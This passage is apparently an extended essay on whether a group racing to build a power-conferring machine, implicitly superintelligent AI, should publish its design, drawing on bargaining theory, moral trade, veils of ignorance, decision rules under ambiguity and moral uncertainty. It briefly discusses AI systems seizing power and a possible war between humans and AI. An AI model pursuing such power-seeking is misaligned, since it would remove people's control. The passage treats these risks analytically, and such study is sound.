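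Similar values can make compromise harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. So the Pluralists should not assume that the rival most like them is the least dangerous.

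The best reply to the fragility argument is that it requires a ruler who pursues a single goal to the exclusion of everything else. The Scholars' rule is nearly worthless to the Pluralists only because the Scholars put every spare unit into libraries. If they spent a twentieth of the 990 on varied towns, a Pluralist with modest wants might be quite content.

A rival's scruples can also matter more than its ultimate aims. Carlsmith argues that AI systems with imperfect goals could still be safe if they reliably refused to take certain actions, such as seizing power. Similarly, if the Scholars would never evict anyone, the existing towns would survive no matter what the Scholars wanted to build on empty land. But the Pluralists would need some reason to expect those scruples to last once nobody could enforce them.

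### Whether a ruler would come round

A rival's present aims would matter less if most people came to similar values once they had power and time to think. *Convergence and Compromise* considers several reasons to expect this and finds them mostly unconvincing. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a much more hopeful case.

The hopeful case starts from the claim that most people have more empathy than cruelty. Competition and fear make them behave worse, and powerful people have faced plenty of both, since a monarch who lost his throne often risked torture and death. They have also had bad advice. A Soviet regional party chief told Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with unchallengeable power and an honest, superhuman adviser would not need to hurt anyone and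 could easily learn of his mistakes. Over decades or centuries, he would probably become a better person.

The essay puts the chance of good or very good long-term results at 90–99%, but presents this as a guess and notes that nobody has ever held such secure power. The estimate also assumes that the ruler controls a superintelligence, which would serve as an honest adviser. The Unifiers' machine would give them security but no such adviser.

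Others might point out that people with very different outlooks already agree in valuing health, wealth and freedom, and that many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy over the past few centuries. Forethought replies that health and wealth help with almost any goal, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people would do once they had plenty of both.

Some apparent agreement is also a response to pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler with sole control would face no such outside pressure.

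Forethought also notes that much past progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued their own case. This is a serious reason to doubt that the Unifiers would improve in office. A ruler can ignore strikes if he needs nobody's labour, and revolts if he can disable every weapon. His subjects could still argue their case, but he would not have to listen.

Good advice may not help if the ruler asks the wrong questions. Forethought compares such a ruler to politicians, who usually choose like-minded advisers and ask them how to carry out their views. A Unifier ruler might ask a brilliant adviser how to make everyone alike without asking whether he should.

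Moral philosophy is not much more reassuring. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinions, Forethought argues, people might discover them and still not act on them, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. If no such truths exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Forethought therefore doubts that being human is enough to make people's values converge. It thinks convergence is more likely to come from something that would also persuade very different minds, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct view.

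A defender of the hopeful view can answer that a ruler might not hold a grudge for centuries. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* suggests that boredom or curiosity would eventually lead most rulers to reconsider, and that few would give up their freedom to change course. But a comfortable ruler has little reason to question himself, and as an earlier section explained, a believer might use new technology to make his beliefs permanent.

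The Pluralists can allow for a change of heart without relying on one. Suppose they give the ruler a 50% chance of reflecting sincerely and, if he does, a 50% chance of coming to share their values completely. The combined chance of one in four lowers their enmity from 0.9 to about 0.68 and the highest acceptable disaster risk from 33% to about 20%. Reflection would have to be much more reliable than this to remove the case for a hedge.

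### Misjudging the rival

The Pluralists may also be wrong about what the Unifiers want now. People often mistake a disagreement about facts for a disagreement about values. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Each might think the other heartless, although both want the same things for the dying.

Conflict can make a rival look worse than it would be in control. If the Unifiers spy on the Pluralists' engineers, the spying may show how they would govern, or only how they behave when they are afraid of losing. The Pluralists are afraid too, which gives them a motive to believe the worst about the Unifiers.

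It is just as possible to underestimate how bad the rival's control would be. People with unusual moral views have good reasons to hide them, because they can lose friends, trade and cooperation if they dissent openly. Forethought points out that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. A rival that still needs other people's goodwill may therefore sound more tolerant than it is, and sole control would remove its reason to pretend.

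Better information about ordinary Unifiers would correct only part of the error. The Pluralists might discover that the typical Unifier is much friendlier than they feared, but a Unifier state would follow its leaders, who may be more extreme than the public and might no longer depend on its support. Similarly, a company's employees may be decent people who have no say in how the directors use the machine.

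If the Pluralists are unsure about enmity, they can average their estimates, as long as their chance of winning and their share after publication are the same in each case. For example, if they think enmity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, they can use 0.55, which makes the highest acceptable disaster risk about 15%. Evidence that the Unifiers are milder than they seem would lower both the average and the disaster risk the Pluralists should accept.

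### Who ends up in charge

A group's stated values describe its members at best, but sole control may put one person in charge, and that person is unlikely to be typical. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Someone with that attitude would stop competing for power fairly early. Those who keep competing are more likely to be people who always want more power, and one of them may end up ruling even if most of the group is easily satisfied.

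Suppose 95% of Unifiers would govern mildly, with an enmity of 0.3, and 5% would govern so harshly that the Pluralists would consider it as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1. The average enmity among Unifiers is then about 0.34. But if a harsh Unifier is six times as likely as a mild one to win the struggle for leadership, the chance of a harsh ruler rises from 5% to 24%. The ruler's average enmity is then about 0.47, and the highest acceptable disaster risk rises from 8% to 12%.

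*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. It gives the people most likely to gain control of superhuman AI a 1–10% chance of being truly horrible rulers, but expects secure power to make most of the others better people. One reader commented that people who torture others for a small profit are simply evil, and that their having a motive is no comfort. The author replied that profit would no longer matter to someone who could have anything he wanted.

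The reply works for land and money, but rulers also want things that wealth cannot buy. The essay itself lists among the risks that a ruler might want adulation and control people's minds to get it. His subjects could refuse to admire him however rich he was, so he would still have a reason to coerce them.

The formulas in the previous section value a Pluralist victory at 1, which assumes that the winning leader would do exactly what the group wants. But a Pluralist leader would also have come through a struggle, and might not. If victory is worth only 0.8 on average, the value of keeping the design secret falls from 0.37 to 0.31 at an enmity of 0.9. Publishing is still worth 0.55 if no disaster happens, so the highest acceptable disaster risk rises from 33% to about 44%. A group can therefore have a reason to publish as a hedge against its own leaders as well as its rival's.

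Publishing the technology could also lead to a worse ruler. The essay argues that when many people hold a technology that lets them invent new weapons, the struggle among them favors the most ruthless. Nobody wins that struggle if publication prevents sole control for good, but if publication only postpones it, the eventual ruler may be worse than the Unifier the Pluralists feared.

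## Reasons both sides could accept

So far the Pluralists have judged the bet on publication only by their own values. The Unifiers can make the same calculation, since they also fear their rival's control, cannot be sure of winning, and might prefer a guaranteed share. The Pluralists don't need the Unifiers' permission to publish, but if both groups have a reason to want the machine spread, the Pluralists can justify publication even to people who reject their values.

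### Splitting the prize

Suppose the two groups have equal chances of winning and each has an enmity of 1, so losing is worth nothing. If the value of influence grows with its square root, a coin toss for sole control is worth 0.5 to each group and a sure half is worth about 0.71. Both groups therefore prefer the sure half, even if they share no values. As Tomasik argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), people can gain by compromising even with those whose goals they find worthless or alarming.

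Optimism can prevent the deal. If both groups have linear values and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, neither will accept less than 60% of the influence, so their demands add up to 120%. But if the race carries a 30% risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the influence to each group. Their demands then add up to 84%, which leaves room for a deal.

The table shows the smallest share each group would accept if each thinks it has a 0.6 probability of winning and splitting the influence carries no risk of disaster.

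| Returns to influence | Disaster risk from racing | Smallest share each accepts | Total demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 60% | 120% |
| Linear | 30% | 42% | 84% |
| Square root | 0% | 36% | 72% |
| Square root | 30% | 18% | 35% |

If splitting the influence also risks disaster, both groups will demand a larger share. With linear values and a 30% risk of disaster from racing, their demands add up to 100% when the split carries a 16% risk. Above that, no division satisfies both groups, even though splitting would still be much safer than racing.

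Publication is also a clumsy way to carry out a deal, because nobody chooses the shares. In an earlier example, it left each group with 30% of the influence and gave the other 40% to towns and clubs. The Pluralists' enmity towards these outsiders was only 0.2, so the result is worth 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 to the Pluralists. The Unifiers place no value on the outsiders' influence, so they get 0.3. They would refuse, because they expect 0.42 from racing.

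The Unifiers might still agree to divide the machine's power with the Pluralists and keep everyone else out. A bargain between two rivals is therefore a reason for those two to share, but it supports wide distribution only if both can tolerate outsiders having some of the power.

### Why rivals fight over what they could divide

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight wars when both would do better to settle. He imagined two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The range is wider if they are averse to risk. A race that may end in disaster is similar to the fight, because the danger makes the race worth less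 to both sides.

States miss such deals partly because each has private knowledge of its own strength and can gain by hiding or exaggerating it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Telling the Russians would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack. The Pluralists have a similar problem if they can prove how close they are to a working machine only by showing the Unifiers the design.

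Rivals who agree about the odds can still fail to reach a deal, because neither can bind itself to keep one. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $80 − $20 = $60 to either person. No split of $100 gives both people $60, so no peaceful agreement will hold.

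Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. He finds no sign that European leaders considered war inevitable for this reason even in July 1914, when they thought the advantage was very large. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power creates a similar difficulty. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that a declining state can have a reason for war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it may fear the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. So if the Pluralists are months from finishing the machine, the Unifiers may attack the workshop even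 if they believe the Pluralists mean well.

Publishing the design can help here because the Pluralists could not take it back, whereas they could later break a promise to use the machine gently. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

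A concession can also make the other side more dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more, and a bloody war followed. If the Unifiers own the best factories, publishing the design may likewise let them demand more. That depends on how much strength everyone else gains at the same time.

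In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. He expects the two sides to misjudge each other because AI abilities are hard to measure, and to distrust any settlement because those abilities may grow in sudden jumps. He suggests monitoring AI abilities more carefully and capping their growth. Human rivals whose technology is improving quickly could also misjudge each other and distrust settlements for these reasons.

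*Fighting rather than Bargaining* observes that long conflicts in which neither side trusts the other often end in negotiated settlements. But it also gives an example in which distrust ruled one out. The Allies in the Second World War demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not think any deal with Hitler would be enforceable.

### Which deal to choose

A bargaining range contains many deals, and the parties have to pick one. The mathematician John Nash proposed measuring how much each party gains from a deal compared with having no deal, then choosing the deal with the largest product of gains. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts this rule with the utilitarian method of adding up everyone's welfare. Nash's rule suits people who share no values because it needs no common scale. If the Unifiers doubled every number they use to measure their own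 satisfaction, the utilitarian method might favor them more, but the same deal would still have the largest product.

Suppose both groups have linear values and an enmity of 1, and agree that the Pluralists have a 30% chance of winning a race that carries a 30% risk of disaster. Racing is worth 0.21 to the Pluralists and 0.49 to the Unifiers. A safe deal would save the 0.30 lost to the risk of disaster. Nash's rule divides this gain equally, giving the Pluralists 36% of the influence and the Unifiers 64%.

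The weaker side does better as the race becomes more dangerous. If the disaster risk were 60%, Nash's rule would give the Pluralists 42%. They could therefore improve their terms by making the race more dangerous, or by convincing the Unifiers that it is, even though the argument was supposed to reduce danger.

The result also depends on what would happen without a deal. The essay *Gains from trade* explains that this is clear when each party can go home with the goods it brought. It is not obvious for rivals who might race, sabotage each other or go to war. The essay also objects that multiplying people's utilities has no intrinsic meaning.

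People do not always follow Nash's rule. *What Price Compromise?* reports an experiment in which two players had to agree on one of three options. Two options each favoured a different player, and the third was a fair compromise that Nash's theory excluded. The players chose the compromise fairly often. A visibly fair division may therefore win support for reasons the theory leaves out.

Whatever rule they use, bargainers have little reason to give influence to anyone who cannot disrupt the deal. Tomasik accepts this, writing that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". A town that could never build a machine would have no power to bargain for one, though it might receive one if the Pluralists publish.

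### Trading between moral views

People who disagree about what is right can sometimes each get more of what they want by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines a moral trade as one made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the world's poorest people. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

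People can trade even on an issue where they want exactly opposite things. Ord describes two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign about gun control, one for it and one against. They agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each believes that making both campaign donations would be like giving their own side $500 unopposed. Both still gain from the deal if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

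The Pluralists and the Unifiers could likewise each move a hundred engineers from the race to building hospitals. This would be a moral trade, but it would slow the race without spreading the technology. Publishing the design could be part of another trade if the Unifiers offered something in return.

Tomasik's main example is closer to a division of control. Animal welfarists want to get rid of much of nature because wild animals suffer, while deep ecologists want to preserve it. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a race for control of the future and values its own victory at 100. They might agree to remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as some insects, and keep the large and rare ones. If each side values this compromise at about 60, both do better than the 50 they could expect from racing. As in the earlier trade over city and countryside laws, each side gives up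 what matters less to it.

The Unifiers may be unwilling to trade even when they would gain. Tomasik cites research on "sacred values", which people refuse to exchange for ordinary goods. Offering people money for a concession can make them less willing to compromise, but they may trade one sacred value for another. The Pluralists might therefore achieve more by promising to protect the Unifiers' holy places than by offering cash.

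Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Each party needs to know that the other is keeping the deal, which inspections or deposits can help to show. Each also needs to know that the other would not have done the same thing for nothing, which is harder to establish. If the Pluralists already favour publishing by their own calculation, the Unifiers have no reason to pay them for it. A market in concessions can also encourage threats. Ord suggests that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop. A group might start building a dangerous machine for the same reason.

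### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Bargaining favours people with power, but some arguments for sharing are meant to remove this advantage. They are based on what a person would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of society he or she will be.

The economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. If that observer follows expected utility theory, they will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Suppose 30% of the country are Pluralists and 70% are Unifiers, each group's chance of winning matches its size, and both have an enmity of 1. The average value of a race without disaster risk is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

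If the groups instead share influence in proportion to their size, the average is still 0.58 with linear values. With square-root returns it rises to about 0.75, so the observer would accept a disaster risk of up to 23% in order to share. The earlier result about diminishing returns therefore still holds behind the veil. With linear values, the observer would prefer to give the Unifiers sole control, because that fully satisfies 70% of the people.

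This reasoning requires a way to compare a Pluralist's life under the Unifiers with a Unifier's life among the Pluralists. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, shows that Harsanyi's argument depends on every observer ranking such lives the same way. Otherwise each observer ends up with a different formula, and a Pluralist and a Unifier could both be perfectly impartial and still disagree. The Pluralist might think that a Unifier who has to put up with variety loses very little, while the Unifier might think that a Pluralist forced to conform is better off.

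The philosopher John Rawls gave the chooser less information in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind his veil of ignorance do not know their place in society, how likely they are to end up in any particular place, or even their own idea of a good life. He argued that they would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off. They would have a strong reason to reject sole control, because it could leave the losing group unable to live by its own values. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and his argument applies less clearly when the alternative to sole control might destroy that society.

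Both versions ask people to choose as if their own values might be different. The Unifiers could answer that they know how everyone should live and see no reason to choose as if they didn't. A veil of ignorance may persuade people who already want to be fair to different ways of life, but the Pluralists' commitment to such fairness is roughly what the Unifiers reject.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

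Suppose both groups nevertheless say they want the machine spread. The Pareto principle in economics holds that society should follow a preference everyone shares. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that applying this principle is a mistake when people agree on a choice but disagree about the reasons for it. He calls such agreement "spurious unanimity", and it can arise even when everyone is rational. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates his idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

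The same thing can happen with distribution. Suppose both groups have linear values and an enmity of 1, and agree that a race would be safe and that each has an even chance of winning. Publishing carries a 20% risk of disaster. The Pluralists think they would have 70% of the influence afterwards because people love freedom, while the Unifiers think they would have 70% because people want order. Each group values publishing at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and racing at 0.5, so both want to publish.

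The shares they expect add up to 140%, so at least one group is wrong. If each would get half, publishing is worth only 0.4 to either group, and both should prefer the race. Overconfidence about their shares makes them accept a bad deal, whereas overconfidence about the race made them reject a good one.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made a similar objection in 2004, using the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each expects to win. They proposed that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this rule, society would not have to follow the agreement to publish in the last example, but it would have to follow the agreement to split the influence instead of tossing a coin, because both groups accept the odds and each would rather have half than risk getting nothing.

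Even if both groups view the evidence the same way, they may not share a reason for their verdict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who accept the same range of probabilities without settling on one. For example, both groups might agree that the Pluralists would keep somewhere between 30% and 70% of the influence after publishing. Both then refuse to call secrecy at least as good as publishing, the Pluralists because they might keep 70% and the Unifiers because the Pluralists might keep only 30%.

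The two groups can test their agreement by telling each other what share they expect. If the shares add up to more than 100%, both should reconsider, though in practice they may not. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in an international crisis took an opponent's firmness as evidence that their own side was weaker than they had thought.

Mongin's objection goes further than the disagreement about probabilities. He thinks unanimity can also be spurious when people agree on the facts but value the outcomes differently. He is asking whether an outsider must judge a choice to be better because everyone prefers it, and he separates this from whether people have the right to make the choice. He allows that voters can legitimately elect a president whom many of them support only for tactical reasons. Similarly, Victoria and Paul may make their trade even though they like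 it for different reasons. Two groups that agree to publish may also have given each other permission to take the risk, but their agreement is still poor evidence that publishing is wise.

### People with no seat at the table

The Pluralists and the Unifiers cannot give permission on anyone else's behalf by making a deal with each other. Ord warns that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only in the view of those who make it. He thinks trades would rarely do more harm than good overall if people of all views took part. This is less reassuring when only two groups bargain and everyone else shares the danger.

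In a hypothetical country, 10% of the people are Pluralists, 10% are Unifiers and the rest would be equally content under either. The two rival groups have equal chances of winning, an enmity of 1 and square-root returns, and a race would carry no risk of disaster. The two groups alone would accept a disaster risk of up to 29% in exchange for a guaranteed half each. Harsanyi's observer, who might turn out to be anyone in the country, would accept only about 4%, because the other 80% gain nothing from the split and could lose everything in a disaster.

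The result would be different if the bystanders also feared sole control, because they too would gain from distribution and might accept more danger than people who don't mind who rules. But the rivals cannot assume that the bystanders share this fear, especially when that assumption supports the deal the rivals already want.

Bystanders have a reason to favour spreading the technology if doing so lowers the risk of disaster. If a race carries a 30% risk and publication only 10%, someone who doesn't care who rules gains from publication without having to trust either side's values. But if publication raises the risk from 10% to 25%, she loses, even if influence is divided fairly.

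Negotiators may ignore losses to people outside the deal even when those losses would be easy to avoid. Fearon mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that leaders start wars because soldiers and citizens are the ones who suffer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* quotes Jason Matheny's description of extinction risks as market failures, in which a person who invests in reducing the danger gets no perceptible benefit from it. A group that spends a year making its design safer likewise bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal.

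Giving every bystander a veto over publication would not solve the problem, because the race would continue and they have not agreed to that either. The negotiators could compensate bystanders for the extra risk or give them representatives with a say in the terms. But people who are not yet born cannot accept payment or choose a representative, so their protection depends on how much the negotiators care about them.

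## Choosing when probabilities or one's own values are in doubt

To use the break-even formula, the Pluralists must estimate their chance of winning and the risk of disaster. Nobody has raced to build such a machine before, so both estimates may be little better than guesses. The formula also assumes that the Pluralists' values are right, which they may doubt.

### Two rules that need no probabilities

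Economists call it ambiguity when people can list what might happen but cannot credibly say how likely each possibility is. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains two rules for such cases. Under maximin, a person picks the action whose worst possible result is best. Under minimax regret, a person picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's value and the value of the best action in the same circumstances.

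Suppose the Pluralists have an enmity of 0.9 and would keep 60% of the influence if they published. Ignoring disasters, publishing is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, no matter who is ahead in the race.

| Action | Value if the Pluralists would win | Value if the Unifiers would win | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Publish | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

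If the Pluralists hold back and the Unifiers win, the Pluralists get 0.10 instead of the 0.64 they would get by publishing, a regret of 0.54. If they publish when they would have won by holding back, they get 0.64 instead of 1, a regret of 0.36. Both rules favour publishing. To apply expected utility theory, the Pluralists would need to know whether their chance of winning was below 60%.

The result changes once the Pluralists admit that publishing might cause a disaster. If it did, publishing would be worth 0, while holding back would still be worth 1 or 0.10, depending on who won. The next table shows what happens as the Pluralists add possibilities to their list.

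| What the Pluralists think could happen | Worst value if they hold back | Worst value if they publish | Largest regret if they hold back | Largest regret if they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group could win | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Publishing could also cause a disaster | 0.10 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Secrecy could cause one too | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

With the second list, maximin and minimax regret both favour secrecy. With the third, maximin ranks the two actions equally because either could end in disaster, but minimax regret still favours secrecy.

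The result therefore depends on the list of possibilities, and neither rule helps the Pluralists write it. An opponent of publication only has to describe some way it could ruin the country. Under expected utility theory a one-in-a-million disaster would hardly matter, but under these rules it counts as much as a likely one. Manski wants people to build the list from plausible theory and available data. He also warns that it contains only "known unknowns", so the rules don't protect against dangers nobody has imagined.

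Whoever supplies the evidence can also influence the choice. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that, in a standard model of choosing between treatments, selected information can lead a person who minimises regret to any action. This holds if the person must choose a single action, but not if they can mix actions.

### When the risk lies within a range

The Pluralists may know enough to say that publishing carries between a 10% and a 50% risk of disaster, but no more than that. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski mentions versions of both rules for people who can set such limits on probabilities. They compare each option's worst average value, or its largest average regret, anywhere in the range.

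At a 50% risk, publishing is worth 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is still better than 0.10, the worst outcome of holding back. Maximin therefore favours publishing. But if the Pluralists would have won by holding back, they lose 0.68 by publishing at that risk. The most they could lose by holding back is about 0.48, if the Unifiers win and the risk from publishing was only 10%. Minimax regret therefore favours holding back.

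If the lower limit is zero, maximin favours publishing when the upper limit is below about 84%, while minimax regret favours it only when the upper limit is below about 28%. A group that adopts maximin because it sounds careful could therefore accept a very large risk of disaster. Maximin guards against the worst result under consideration, and at an enmity of 0.9 that result is Unifier rule until the risk of disaster becomes very high.

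The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead people to ignore evidence, however much they collect. Manski agrees and prefers minimax regret. He explains that in common medical trials, using minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better, while using maximin means ignoring the results.

One drawback of minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose the Pluralists, still facing a risk of 10% to 50%, could also raid the Unifiers' workshop. A raid is worth 0.9 if the Unifiers are ahead, but 0 if the Pluralists are ahead, because it would start a ruinous war needlessly. The largest regret is now 1 for the raid, 0.8 for secrecy and 0.68 for publishing, so the Pluralists should publish. If the Unifiers then move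 their workshop out of reach, the Pluralists should go back to secrecy, although nothing about secrecy or publishing has changed.

Chernoff thought this a serious fault. The economist Amartya Sen argued that violating such a principle is not enough to condemn a rule without looking at the context. Manski adds that the effect on people's welfare is what matters, and that minimax regret need not lead anyone to choose an action that is worse than another whatever happens. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but the Pluralists should still be suspicious of anyone who proposes a far-fetched option.

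### Releasing part of the technology

There may be choices besides holding back and publishing everything. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everybody and kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Only a community, not a single patient, can divide the risk this way. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

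The Pluralists could similarly give the machine to some towns and not others. Suppose first that there is no risk of disaster and that giving it to a certain fraction of towns moves the outcome the same fraction of the way from secrecy to full publication. Under minimax regret, they should then give it to 60% of towns. Their regret is 60% of 0.36 if they would have won and 40% of 0.54 if the Unifiers would have won, both about 0.22. Giving it to more towns would raise the first figure, and giving it to fewer would raise the second.

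*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for the regret that remains after the best split, which is the product of the two largest regrets divided by their sum. Here, 0.54 × 0.36 ÷ 0.90 gives the same 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the better of the two all-or-nothing choices. Maximin favours releasing the machine to all the towns, because the worst value improves with every additional town.

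With linear values, the fraction that minimax regret selects always equals the share the Pluralists would keep after full publication, here 60%. Greater enmity raises both regrets in the same proportion, so the split doesn't change.

The effects of a real release may not be proportional to its size. Two or three outside owners might be enough to stop the Unifiers from taking over, so a small release could give most of the protection. Or the first towns might copy the machine for their neighbours, soon turning a 60% release into a full one. The Pluralists could make the average effect proportional by drawing lots, with a 60% chance of publishing everything. But the draw would still result in either full publication or complete secrecy, so it would not rule out either error.

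Disasters are an even worse fit. If the harm from a disaster grew in proportion to the number of towns that had the machine, minimax regret would still favour releasing it to about 35% of them. But if one careless town could destroy the whole country, releasing even one copy would risk everything, so the Pluralists' largest regret would be 1 for any release and the rule would favour complete secrecy.

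Manski recognises this limit, writing that a government could vary its rules on carbon emissions from one household to the next but could not confine the effects, because "we inhabit one Earth". He also reports in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* that minimax regret still recommends a split in many problems where one person's treatment affects another's results. So interaction between towns does not rule out partial release, but the Pluralists would have to work out the effects of each release and could not rely on the 60% figure.

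A gradual release can also provide information. In an example from Manski, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 grades of high school on average. With a new summer programme, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Minimax regret initially assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first grade, so the programme's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the fraction assigned to it rises to 40%. As more results arrive, the fraction rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

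The Pluralists could likewise give the machine to a few towns first and watch how those towns use it. This is useful if careless owners have small accidents before large ones. The evidence comes too late if the first accident is the disaster, or if the towns have already shared the design, since nobody can take it back.

Some towns would also complain that others received protection first. Manski notes that a random draw gives everyone the same chance beforehand but treats people unequally afterwards. Societies accept this inequality for jury service and accepted it for the Vietnam draft. People may be less willing to accept it if the losing towns have no defence against the winners.

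### Doubting one's own values

So far, the Pluralists have wanted to spread power because somebody else might misuse it, but they might also want to because they could be wrong themselves. Philosophers call doubt about what is right or good, rather than about facts, "moral uncertainty". One reason for such doubt, repeated in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), is that when people disagree widely about moral theories, any single theory is unlikely to be correct.

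Moral doubt can replace one of the argument's five premises. A group that was sure to win appeared to have no reason to share the technology, but it has one if it thinks it might use its victory badly. Suppose the Unifiers have dropped out and the Pluralists are certain to win. Their only neighbours are the Scholars, who prefer libraries to lively towns. The Pluralists think there is a 70% chance that their own values are right and a 30% chance that the Scholars' are.

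One way to decide is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral theories like possible states of the world. As *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains, this works like maximising expected utility, with a person's confidence in each theory taking the place of probability.

Suppose the other group's sole control is worth 0.1 on each view. If the Pluralists are 70% confident in their own view, ruling alone is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. If publication leaves the Pluralists with 60% of the influence and the Scholars with 40%, publishing is worth 0.64 on the Pluralists' view and 0.46 on the Scholars'. The average, weighted by the Pluralists' confidence in each view, is about 0.59, so they should rule alone. With linear values, they should share only if they are less than 50% confident in their own view.

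Diminishing returns again strengthen the case for sharing. If influence has square-root returns on both views, sharing is worth about 0.80 on the Pluralists' view and 0.67 on the Scholars'. The average is 0.76, slightly better than ruling alone, and the Pluralists should share as long as their confidence in their own view is below about 74%. A person who is nearly certain of their own values gains little from sharing as a hedge.

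### Comparing stakes across moral views

These averages assume that a perfect outcome on one view is worth as much as a perfect outcome on the other, but neither view establishes this. As *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains, stretching or shifting a utility function's scale doesn't change the preferences it represents. If each unit of value on the Scholars' view counted ten times as much, the Pluralists should share even if their values were linear and they were 90% confident in their own view.

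A view with large enough stakes can control the decision even if almost nobody believes it. If the multiplier were 1,000, a confidence of about one in a thousand in the Scholars' view would be enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A possible remedy is to rescale the views so that the verdicts of each vary by the same amount, but then no view can give an issue extra weight because its stakes are unusually high.

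*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a further reason why people cannot simply put moral doubt into the usual formula. Under many moral theories, people should not always maximise expected utility. For example, someone might hold that the Pluralists have no right to endanger a bystander, however much good they expect to do. To use the formula, people would have to put a number on how bad it is to break that rule, and the theory may not supply one.

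Bostrom suggested that people unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament, an idea Newberry and Ord (2021) develop in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it, and the person does what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

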